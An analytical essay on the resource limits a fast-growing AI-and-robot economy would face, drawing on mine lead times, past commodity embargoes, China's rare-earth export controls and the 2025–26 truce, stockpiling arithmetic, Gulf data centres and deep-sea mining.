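Mines are among the slowest things people build. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 16 years from discovery to production across 232 mines and projects. The 203 already operating took 14 years on average, and the other 29 will take nearly 30 if they open when their owners or analysts expect. In an earlier study of 127 mines, S&P Global found that the fastest took six years and the slowest 32. An economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in the six years the fastest mine took.

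Manalo's claim that nearly 30 years is five times as long as in the 1990s is misleading, because the study only includes deposits found since 1990. Any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have opened within ten years of discovery. Estimates for the United States also depend heavily on which projects are counted. S&P Global (2024) put the American average at almost 29 years, including projects that hadn't opened yet, while S&P Global (2025) put it at 19.1 years, compared with 15.5 worldwide.

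Robots would shorten some of these delays much more than others. Explorers have to drill a deposit to find out how large and rich it is. Copper explorers now drill to an average depth of about 600 metres, nearly 50% deeper than in 2010. A company with enough machines could drill hundreds of holes at once and analyse the samples the same day. AI could then design the mine and estimate its costs in days instead of years. Robot crews working around the clock would also build roads, mills and power lines faster.

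Digging down to a deep deposit is harder to speed up, because only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft. Permits are the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026 onwards. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona has both problems. Explorers found it a kilometre underground in the 1990s, at a site that Native American tribes consider sacred. A federal court let the mining company take over the land in March 2026, but the project still needs state permits for water, air and waste. Its owners now expect production in the mid-2030s, about forty years after the discovery.

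Governments can also take permits back. Ecuador approved the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked its licence four months later, after protests from farmers and Indigenous groups who feared for their water. A government in a race might override such protests, as it might for power stations.

A fast-growing economy could start with copper deposits that have already been found. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) lists 263 major deposits discovered between 1990 and 2025. Companies haven't started production at 165 of them, and only 17 of those are under construction or close to opening. Only a tenth of the copper in the 263 deposits is in the United States and Canada, while more than half is in Latin America. The deposits contained 1.4 billion tonnes of copper before any mining. That is enough for at most one and a half doublings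 of the copper now in use, so a longer boom would need new discoveries.

### What AI has found so far

AI-guided exploration has so far produced few large discoveries. The best-known project is Mingomba in Zambia, where the American company KoBold Metals uses AI to decide where to drill. Earlier owners had already found copper there, so KoBold has learned more about a known deposit. Investors are hopeful, and the IEA reports that venture capital for mining increasingly goes to AI. The USGS also uses AI in a national survey that maps minerals from aircraft.

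S&P Global recorded no major copper discovery in 2025, and the world has found less copper since 2000 than in the 1990s alone. This is weak evidence against AI's ability to find copper, because S&P Global counts a deposit only after years of drilling have shown how much copper it holds. It dates each discovery to the first successful drilling, so it may yet add some for 2025. The company also attributes much of the decline to where miners look. In 2025, they allocated 43% of copper exploration budgets to existing mines and 25% to the search for entirely new deposits.

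Choosing better drill sites may not be enough to transform the search. In the United States, 27% of copper drillholes since 2021 have given significant results, so even perfect site selection by AI could raise that rate by a factor of at most 3.7. AI could do more by finding kinds of deposit that explorers now miss, especially under thick layers of younger rock. The main obstacle to finding these may be a lack of good data. In Saudi Arabia, the state mining company has formed a venture with the oil company Aramco to search for buried copper, using ninety years of underground surveys that Aramco made while looking for oil.

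### How the United States became rich in minerals

The best historical reason to expect more ore comes from the economic historians Gavin Wright and Paul David, who argue that Americans largely created their country's mineral wealth in the nineteenth century. Mining law gave prospectors a secure claim to what they found. The USGS, which Congress founded in 1879, published maps that anyone could use, and new mining schools trained many engineers. Geologists learned from each discovery where to look next, and each new mine made it worth building railways and smelters that later mines could use.

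Copper is a good example. In the early 1900s, engineers at Bingham Canyon in Utah began to profit from ore that was only about 2% copper by mining and processing it on an enormous scale. Most miners had considered such rock worthless. By 1913 the United States produced more than half of the world's copper. Today it has about 5% of world reserves, partly because it has used up much of its best ore and partly because other countries have since explored their land more thoroughly.

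America's recent losses in mineral production also fit the argument. According to the USGS, the United States was the world's dominant producer of lithium in the mid-1990s and a close second to China in rare earths. It now imports most of the lithium and rare earths it uses, although it still has large deposits of both. World lithium output grew enormously over the same period, but most of the new mines and refineries were built in other countries.

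Robots might find much more ore, but David and Wright's account gives little reason to expect this within a few years, because the American rise took decades and relied on much richer ore than what remains. Countries other than the leader could also find more ore. According to BOFIT, China spent more than $15 billion exploring for ore at home in 2024.

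## How long a supplier's leverage lasts

China refines 99% of the world's gallium, but this gives it power over a customer only until the customer finds another source or learns to do without it. In past embargoes, that took from nine months to more than a decade. An economy that doubled every year would lose much more in that time than a slower-growing one, though its machines might find a way around the shortage sooner.

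### Oil in 1973

In October 1973, Arab governments cut their oil production and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, which had supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. World supply fell by about 7%, and the price of a barrel rose from about $3 to almost $12 by January.

The ban on sales to particular countries had little effect, because oil companies sent those countries oil from elsewhere and sold the Arab oil to other customers. But the production cuts hurt every importer. Within weeks, Japan and most of Western Europe had moved closer to the Arab position in public statements. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, after American diplomats negotiated a partial Israeli withdrawal in Egypt, much less than the full withdrawal from occupied territory that the producers had demanded.

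The oil producers won their main concessions within five months but collected scarcity rent for twelve years. Oil companies needed years to open fields in Alaska and the North Sea, and drivers and factory owners were slow to replace inefficient cars and boilers, so the price didn't collapse until 1986.

### Rare earths in 2010

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. At the time, China mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths. Its rare earth shipments to Japan stopped arriving about two weeks after the arrest, and Japan soon released the captain.

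The Chinese government denied there was an embargo, and the political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data. Gholz and Hughes, who interviewed Japanese officials and traders in 2014, think China did try to interrupt exports and ended the attempt when the captain returned. If so, China won the immediate dispute but got no closer to controlling the islands.

China had also cut its export quota for all countries by about 40% that summer, and by mid-2011 the prices of many rare earths had risen roughly tenfold. Some buyers were hardly affected. When the price of lanthanum rose about eightfold, makers of catalysts for oil refineries raised their prices by only about 5%. Others found ways to use less. Hitachi Metals developed magnets that needed less dysprosium, and the spread of LED lamps reduced demand for the yttrium in fluorescent ones. Smuggling also helped,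 because Japan used so little rare earth that part of one small ship's cargo could supply much of its demand.

A stockpile may do little to relieve a shortage at first if buyers fear a worse one later. Gholz and Hughes report that Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had saved a year's supply of waste from magnet factories, which it could recycle at once. Instead of asking for this material, its customers told Santoku to expand the store to two years' supply.

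Most of the price rise had disappeared by the end of 2012. Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japan avoided serious harm even though conditions for an embargo were close to ideal. But the low prices then ruined some of the alternative suppliers. The owner of Mountain Pass, the only large American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015, and Lynas, an Australian producer, survived with help from Japanese investors. China's share of refining stayed very high, so it could use the same leverage again.

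### Russian gas in 2022

Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and it had no terminal for importing gas by ship. In March, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors estimated that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups estimated a loss of 6 to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the use of such mathematical models irresponsible, and Germany continued to buy Russian gas.

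Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% in June 2022 and stopped it completely at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecasts with what followed. Germany lost supplies equal to 41% of its normal gas consumption. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it replaced most of this with gas from Norway, the United States and elsewhere, and reduced consumption by 20%. Output grew by almost 2% in 2022 but shrank by about half a percent over the winter.

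Production of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by almost 20%, but the damage didn't spread to the factories that use them. The chemical company BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad. Its chief executive had warned in March that a cut-off could destroy the country's prosperity.

Two of the review's three authors had worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. Output is also only one measure of harm. German workers' real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, though gas wasn't the only cause. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that good policy was essential. The German government based its payments to households on their past gas use, so households still saved the full market price of every unit they didn't use. Still, the forecasts of a 12% collapse were clearly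 wrong.

Russia got more from threatening to cut off Germany's gas than from doing it. Moll and colleagues write that fear of a cut-off was partly why the German government seemed cautious about sanctions and help for Ukraine. Once the gas had stopped, Russia had little left to threaten Germany with. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from the end of March, though it would have finished the next winter with its gas stores a quarter full instead of two-thirds full.

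### Why a small shortage is so much easier

The review uses a formula for output from two inputs to explain how Germany avoided a larger loss of output. Gas accounted for about 1% of German spending. If nothing could replace it, a 20% cut in gas supply would reduce output by 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, the loss falls to 2.7%. The table extends this calculation to larger cuts.

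| Cut in supply | Output lost, no substitution | Output lost, elasticity 0.05 | Output lost, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 1.6% |

A little flexibility therefore helps a lot in a small shortage but hardly at all in a large one. Germany had to cut its consumption by only a fifth because other countries had gas to sell. Without other suppliers, and with the elasticity still at 0.05, Germany could have lost closer to a quarter of its output.

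But the elasticity soon changes. Moll and colleagues point out that a glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German company made the switch when given more time. How long a supplier's leverage lasts depends on how quickly such changes add up.

### China's controls since 2023

In August 2023, China began requiring its exporters to get licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military sensors. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had recently restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its restrictions, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

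The ban did little damage, and the American government made no obvious concession. In the five months after the ban, American companies bought about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, far more than usual, and some of it probably came from China. The USGS had estimated that a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the United States $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its output.

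Rare earths gave China much more leverage. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. By May its exports of magnets had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. The United States responded by blocking sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments then struck a deal, and by July China was approving licences faster and the United States had lifted the software ban, which lasted about five weeks. The United States also let the chip company Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to China, and the commerce secretary linked this decision to the supply of magnets.

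A second round began that autumn. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs American export controls, extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. The Affiliates Rule, as it is known, covered many Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some battery materials and industrial diamonds. As Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains, China also claimed for the first time the right to control foreign products that contain its rare earths, much as the United States already did with chips.

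### The truce and its renewal

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended its newest controls for a year and later did the same with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It also promised to buy soybeans and restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, which National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes as part of the exchange.

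The two governments described the result differently. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. According to the accountancy firm EY (2025), China was to issue general licences for American users and their suppliers, which the White House regarded as removing the earlier controls in practice. But China never repealed the licensing system it introduced in April, and exporters still need permission for each sale of those seven rare earths.

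When the truce fell due in November 2026, both sides extended it by only two months.

| Measure | Agreed in autumn 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
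| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | General licences promised | Still in force |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended for a year | Suspension extended |

China announced the first extension on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and the second on 24 November (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The ban on sales to the American military remained in force throughout (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) covers the American side of the bargain, and Ma's *China extends pause on US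 tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) covers the American side on shipping.

Tariffs between the United States and China remain unsettled. American courts have struck down the ones Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the US government plans to replace them under another law. The two countries have proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of trade, but AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported in November that they had not finalised the plan.

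A week after the extension, the United States announced new rules on AI chips, and China objected. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that companies will need licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that data centres will need licences to offer large amounts of computing to Chinese clients. Trump and Xi were friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their disputes over chips and export controls were no closer to a settlement. The two leaders may meet again in Florida in December, before the truce runs out.

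China has used its control of rare earths to win concessions, including the suspension of an American export control. It has also kept most of its leverage, because it can reinstate its own suspended controls within weeks. But repeated short extensions of China's suspension give buyers a reason to keep looking for other suppliers, which a permanent agreement might have removed.

### A shortage during the truce

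Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths that still need export licences. Manufacturers use small amounts of it in coatings that protect chipmaking equipment from hot, reactive gas. They also use it in coatings that protect turbine blades from heat, including those in the gas turbines that a fast-growing economy would want for its power stations.

In November 2026, yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, 125 times the Chinese price, according to Huxiu's *比中国贵125倍，欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In North America it cost about 185 times the Chinese price. Dysprosium cost around 20 times as much outside China as inside, and gallium 12 times, even though China had suspended its ban on gallium sales to American buyers.

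Japan was in a worse position than the United States. China had tightened its export controls on Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. In the first nine months of the year, China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japan bought more from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials, said in August that it had none to spare for export.

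The effects on output have been small so far. Two North American coating companies told Reuters in February that they had paused part of their production. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and turned away smaller customers. But the Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI say their production is unaffected. Stocks held by traders and coating companies can hide a shortage for months, so the effects may still grow.

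Supply is a bigger problem than price. Before the shortage, Japan imported about 1,300 tonnes of yttrium a year. That much would cost $1.5 billion at the European price, less than 0.04% of Japan's output, but sellers don't have it. Huxiu quotes a mining executive who suspects that the yttrium on sale outside China is mostly left over from before the controls. Most new projects in Japan, the United States and Europe will not add to supply until 2027 or 2028. By then, buyers will have needed two to three and a half years to replace a material they use in tiny quantities. This makes the quick recovery after 2010 look less reassuring. That interruption was short, and Japanese companies probably had at least six months of stock.

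### Stockpiles, price floors and new plants

Investors in a new refinery worry that China will end its restrictions and push prices back down, as happened after 2011. A price floor protects them. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. The guarantee lasts ten years and was set at almost twice the market price at the time. The company recorded $8.1 million of income from it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026), so the policy costs the government little when market prices are high. MP Materials plans to have the capacity to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year once a new factory opens, but it will not begin commissioning that factory until 2028.

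The same article quotes Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott, who argue that secure supply takes refineries, metalworks and magnet factories as well as mines. Sprott profits from mining investments, so it would benefit from government support for the industry, but the history of Mountain Pass backs up their argument. For years after the mine reopened, its owners sent most of its concentrate to China for refining.

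Governments have also made supply agreements with allies. In 2011, Japanese state-backed investors lent money to Lynas in return for about 8,500 tonnes of rare earths a year for ten years. In October 2025, the United States and Australia agreed to support a plant in Western Australia that could produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year. That is more than five times present American use, so in principle it would end American dependence on Chinese gallium. But if American use doubled every year, it would exceed the plant's capacity in about two years and five months.

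Stockpiling has gone less smoothly. In August 2025, the Department of Defense invited offers for up to 7,500 tonnes of cobalt over five years, equal to about nine months of American use, but cancelled the purchase in October. In February 2026, Trump announced Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile for manufacturers. Japan keeps the size of its stockpiles secret.

A stockpile is much cheaper to build before a dispute. Five years' supply of yttrium oxide for Japan would cost about $60 million at the Chinese price and $7.5 billion at the European one. Governments can't stockpile everything, but countries use only small amounts of many of the minerals with the most concentrated refining. A government that waited for an embargo before stockpiling these minerals would save very little and could lose a great deal.

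### When the buyer doubles every year

Fast growth uses up a stockpile sooner. A stockpile that would last five years at the present rate of use would last only 2.2 years if use doubled every year.

| Stockpile, in years of present use | Lifetime, use doubling every 2 years | Lifetime, use doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 9 months |
| 5 | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
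| 10 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

These figures assume that the embargo starts today. If it started two years from now, use would have risen fourfold and the same five-year stockpile would last only 11 months. To keep five years of cover, the government would have to buy about three and a half times as much for the stockpile each year as its factories used. A large stockpile is therefore mainly useful at the start of rapid growth.

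A stoppage also reduces output more when the economy is growing fast. If output doubles every year and a missing input halts growth for six months, the economy loses half a doubling. Output will be about 30% lower than it would have been, and will stay that far behind for as long as growth continues at the old rate.

| Length of the pause | Output lost, doubling every 30 years | Output lost, doubling every year |
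|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 6% |
| 3 months | 0.6% | 16% |
| 6 months | 1.1% | 29% |
| 1 year | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2 years | 4.5% | 75% |

Under hyperbolic growth, the loss from a pause gets larger over time. Suppose the economy would have doubled in its first year and again in the next six months. If it pauses for six months at the start, it will be half as large after eighteen months as it would have been without the pause, and a third as large after twenty-one months.

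The assumption that growth only pauses could overstate or understate the loss. Factories might keep building everything that doesn't contain the missing mineral. When chips were scarce in 2021, car makers parked thousands of nearly finished vehicles and completed them once the chips arrived. A robot industry could do the same with robots that lacked only their magnets, and much of the lost growth would then return quickly. But if machines broke down for lack of spare parts, output would fall, not just stop growing.

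A supplier could slow a fast-growing customer without an embargo by refusing to sell more than it does now, and could truthfully say that it had not cut supply. Suppose the input accounts for 1% of spending and the elasticity is 0.05, as in the German example, while the customer's supply of everything else doubles every year. The input would be 20% short of what the economy needed after four months and 50% short after a year. However many machines the customer built, its output could never rise more than 27% above its starting level unless it found a substitute or another supplier.

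### How fast machines could replace a supplier

All this assumes that finding a replacement takes as long as it does now. If robots could build a refinery in weeks, an embargo might end before the customer's stocks ran out.

In a fast-growing economy, machines would have to build much faster than people do now just to keep the loss from an embargo from rising. If growth stopped during a three-year wait for a refinery, an economy that doubles every thirty years would end up with about 7% less output than it would otherwise have had, because the wait is a tenth of its doubling time. In an economy that doubles every year, the wait would have to shrink to about five weeks to keep the loss at 7%. If robots and AI could build a refinery ten times as fast as people do now, the wait would be a little under four months and the loss about a fifth of output.

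Some steps should speed up by far more than ten times. AI could search for new magnet materials and design the refinery, and a large robot workforce could try several solutions at once, including expensive ones. For example, the economy could recover gallium from ore that refiners already process while also designing chips that don't need it. Other steps will still take time. A company that changes the coating on a turbine blade needs to know that the new coating will survive thousands of hours of heat, and faster tests can reproduce only part of that wear. The German experience is encouraging because the replacements, mainly gas and chemicals from abroad, already existed. The yttrium shortage shows how much longer adaptation takes when someone has to build the replacement.

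A supplier's leverage is therefore probably greatest early, before the buyer has built any replacement capacity. Growth would be slower then, so each month of delay would reduce output by less, but the delay would last much longer. If the economy's first doubling took four years, a three-year stoppage would leave output 41% lower than it would otherwise have been. A few years later, with output doubling annually and replacement taking three months, output would be 16% lower. A supplier would also have more leverage in the early years because the race would be closer.

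A supplier that understood this would have reason to use its leverage before it faded, perhaps by demanding a share in the leader's technology at the start. But the German case suggests that a threat is most useful before the supplier carries it out, and an early embargo would also push the leader to build refineries sooner. China's present policy of licences and short extensions preserves the threat while its companies keep earning from most buyers. The American government could use the same years to prepare, as it has begun to do with price floors.

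### Withholding chips and AI

The leader can also refuse to sell. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, and the 2025 software ban shows it will use such restrictions in a dispute over minerals. The rules announced in November 2026 go further by covering computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A leader in AI could similarly stop foreigners from using its models.

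This leverage may last longer than a mineral supplier's. Refining rare earths is difficult and dirty, but companies outside China already know how to do it. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that only one Dutch company sells, and China has spent years trying to copy them. But Chinese companies make their own AI chips and models, and American restrictions give them a protected market, much as Chinese restrictions help MP Materials.

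Chips already delivered keep working, which limits the harm from an embargo at first. But if a country's need for computing doubled every year, those chips would meet only a quarter of its needs after two years.

If the supplier needed the leader's chips or AI to grow, the leader could protect its lead by retaliating. If both economies were doubling every year, a six-month mineral embargo that halted only the leader's growth would cut a fourfold lead to about 2.8-fold. If the leader withheld its chips and halted the supplier's growth too, its lead would stay fourfold, but both would be about 30% poorer than if trade had continued. The side that replaced its missing input first would then gain on the other.

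Retaliation would still not deter some governments. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might sacrifice its own growth to slow the leader, particularly if a friendly third country kept growing. The present truce has held partly because neither the United States nor China is in that position yet.

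## Whether a leader can draw on resources beyond its borders

A shortage of land or ore at home stops a country's growth only if it cannot use land or ore elsewhere. It could build on foreign soil, buy foreign mines, claim parts of the ocean and space that belong to no state, or take land or ore by force. The table shows how much each area would raise the limit that sunlight sets on the American economy if Americans could use all of that area.

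| Area added to American land | Doublings added to the American ceiling |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0.3 |
| All other land except Antarctica | 3.9 |
| The high seas | 4.7 |
| The rest of the solar system | about 38 |

The first three rows are based on equal sunlight per unit of area. The last row uses Shulman's estimate from the 80,000 Hours interview that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy as the Earth.

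### Data centres in the Gulf

American AI companies began looking abroad because they doubted they could get enough power at home. In late 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the world's AI data centres might need 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW.

One of the largest foreign projects is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts (MW) were due to start up this year, but the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives the figure as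 500 MW. Epoch AI, which tracks the site through satellite images and company statements, still listed it as under construction on 23 November in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and expects the full gigawatt in early 2028.

Each government set conditions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the deal allows the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year and commits it to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's present annual output, so the total probably includes investments it would have made anyway.

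The United States released the chips slowly. Its first licences under the deal covered only American companies operating in the UAE. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the UAE government, G42 and American companies there have since gained the right to import chips without a licence. The United States made this change in recognition of the UAE's support on security, including during the American campaign against Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post.

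That war has also shown that data centres built abroad are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases of Stargate UAE across the country, with some of the computers underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Humain is also going ahead with more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

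Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. But that is less than a fifth of what the IEA expects data centres in the United States to add by 2030. The Gulf states have room to build much more. Saudi Arabia has enough land for today's solar farms to produce about 34 times as much electricity as the United States uses. For now, though, the Gulf states lack the power stations, and in 2023 they generated less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

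### What a host can charge

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines why companies build data centres where they do. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's most advanced AI computing, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. The study uses a financial model to compare the value of a 100 MW data centre over a twelve-year life in ten countries, excluding China. In the model, one in the United States is worth about $10 billion.

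Speed matters most in the model. A year's delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, more than the $440 million it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Construction costs vary between countries but make little difference, because most of the investment goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

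These figures give a rough idea of a host's bargaining power. Without the war, the data centre would be worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States, so the Emirati government could charge its owner about $350 million more than American governments do before the owner would be better off at home. If power shortages delayed American projects by another year, that margin would grow to about $900 million. A leader's limits at home therefore strengthen the bargaining position of the countries it turns to. The war weakens that position. In the model, even a short war makes the data centre worth 1.7% less in the UAE than in the United States, and a long one makes it worth 7.8% less.

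Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. They also want democracies to build more of the world's data centres, and their case against relying on the Gulf supports that goal. But speed would probably still be important even if the model had large errors, and it should matter more the faster the economy grows.

### What the owner keeps

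A host country controls the site and its power supply. It can tax the operator, inspect the building, make foreign companies work with local ones and, in a crisis, switch the computers off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has already sunk money into its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. They compare the influence large hosts could have to that of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and think a host could do real harm with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing if it could credibly threaten to take it offline.

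The foreign developer keeps its software, which soon becomes outdated without updates, but it may not own the chips. Epoch AI thinks the chips in Abu Dhabi probably belong to G42, with OpenAI as the user. But G42 needs new chips every few years, and the American government can still block them. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that when American and UAE officials met in March 2026, the American side made continued access conditional on proof that the UAE was keeping the chips secure.

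Fast growth would weaken the host's threat. If a leader doubled its computing every year and a host switched off 5% of it, the leader would replace the loss in about four weeks. The host would keep the chips, but they would be a shrinking share of the world's computing. The threat would be more serious if the leader had run out of sites at home and kept half its computing abroad, because replacing that would take a year.

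Gulf governments can also offer money. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region are discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. As shareholders, they would have some influence over the company wherever it put its computers.

### Buying mines and land

A leader short of ore could buy mines abroad and ship the metal home. China has done this on a large scale. By 2020, Chinese companies owned or financed 15 of the 19 cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

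Owning a foreign mine gives the buyer a right to its ore only as long as the host country respects that right. In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the host can raise taxes until the owner barely covers its running costs. In the same year, Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines. It deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left the owners of the biggest mines with nothing.

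The Congo has shown that a poor country can restrict exports to a powerful customer. It stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The 2026 quota is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what its mines produce, and Chinese-owned mines are not exempt. The price of cobalt more than doubled during 2025, which made up for much of the lost volume. Cutting exports to every buyer raised the Congo's scarcity rent and was less risky than threatening China alone.

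Vernon's argument applies less well to data centres than to mines, because data centre owners have to keep replacing the chips. A host that takes over a mine can sell the ore to someone else, and the ore stays useful however long the dispute lasts.

Investors would have less to fear from nationalisation in a fast-growing economy. If money invested at home doubled every year, a foreign mine would be worth building only if it repaid its cost in about a year and a half. The host country would need to keep its promises only that long for the investor to come out ahead. But losing the mine in the fifth year would still hurt the leading country, because its factories would then need 32 times as much metal as at the start.

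Land is harder to buy than ore because people already live on it or feel strongly about it. In 2008 the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics negotiated a 99-year lease on 13,000 square kilometres of Madagascar to grow maize and palm oil. Anger over the deal helped bring down the government a few months later, and the new president cancelled the lease. Solar farms like today's could produce about 100 GW on that much land, a fifth of America's present supply. A leader would need many such leases to gain even one doubling, and it would have to use most of the electricity locally or turn it into goods it could ship.

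### The high seas and the seabed

Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that most of the Earth's natural resources lie outside any state's territory. Most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and a country with cheap robots could cover open water with floating solar panels. The dark ocean already absorbs nearly all the light that reaches it, so the panels would add almost no heat.

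Most of the ocean lies outside any country's territory, but under the United Nations law of the sea, coastal states control the fish, minerals and energy within 200 nautical miles of their shores. The high seas beyond that limit cover about 45% of the planet. Any country may use them, but a treaty in force since January 2026 requires its members to assess the environmental effects of new activities there. Storms, salt and distance from customers would make floating solar panels more expensive than panels in a desert, so a leader would probably turn to the ocean only after filling the best land it could get.

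The seabed is closer to commercial use. Between Hawaii and Mexico, potato-sized lumps of metal called nodules lie on the mud four to six kilometres down. In 2013 the marine geologist James Hein and colleagues estimated that this region, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, holds 21 billion tonnes of them. The nodules contain about 274 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the world's reserves on land, and 44 million tonnes of cobalt, roughly four times the land reserves. They also contain 226 million tonnes of copper, which is less than a quarter of land reserves but still a large supply for one country. If American copper use doubled every year, the country's own reserves would last four years, and the nodules' copper would extend this to 6.4 years.

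Countries disagree about who may mine the deep seabed. The law of the sea treaty calls it the "common heritage of mankind" and gives control of it to the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members. The Authority has issued exploration contracts, several of them to Chinese organisations, but its members have argued for years over the rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined the treaty. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law from 1980, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within days. China and the head of the Authority objected that no country could authorise such mining alone. In January 2026, the American ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time.

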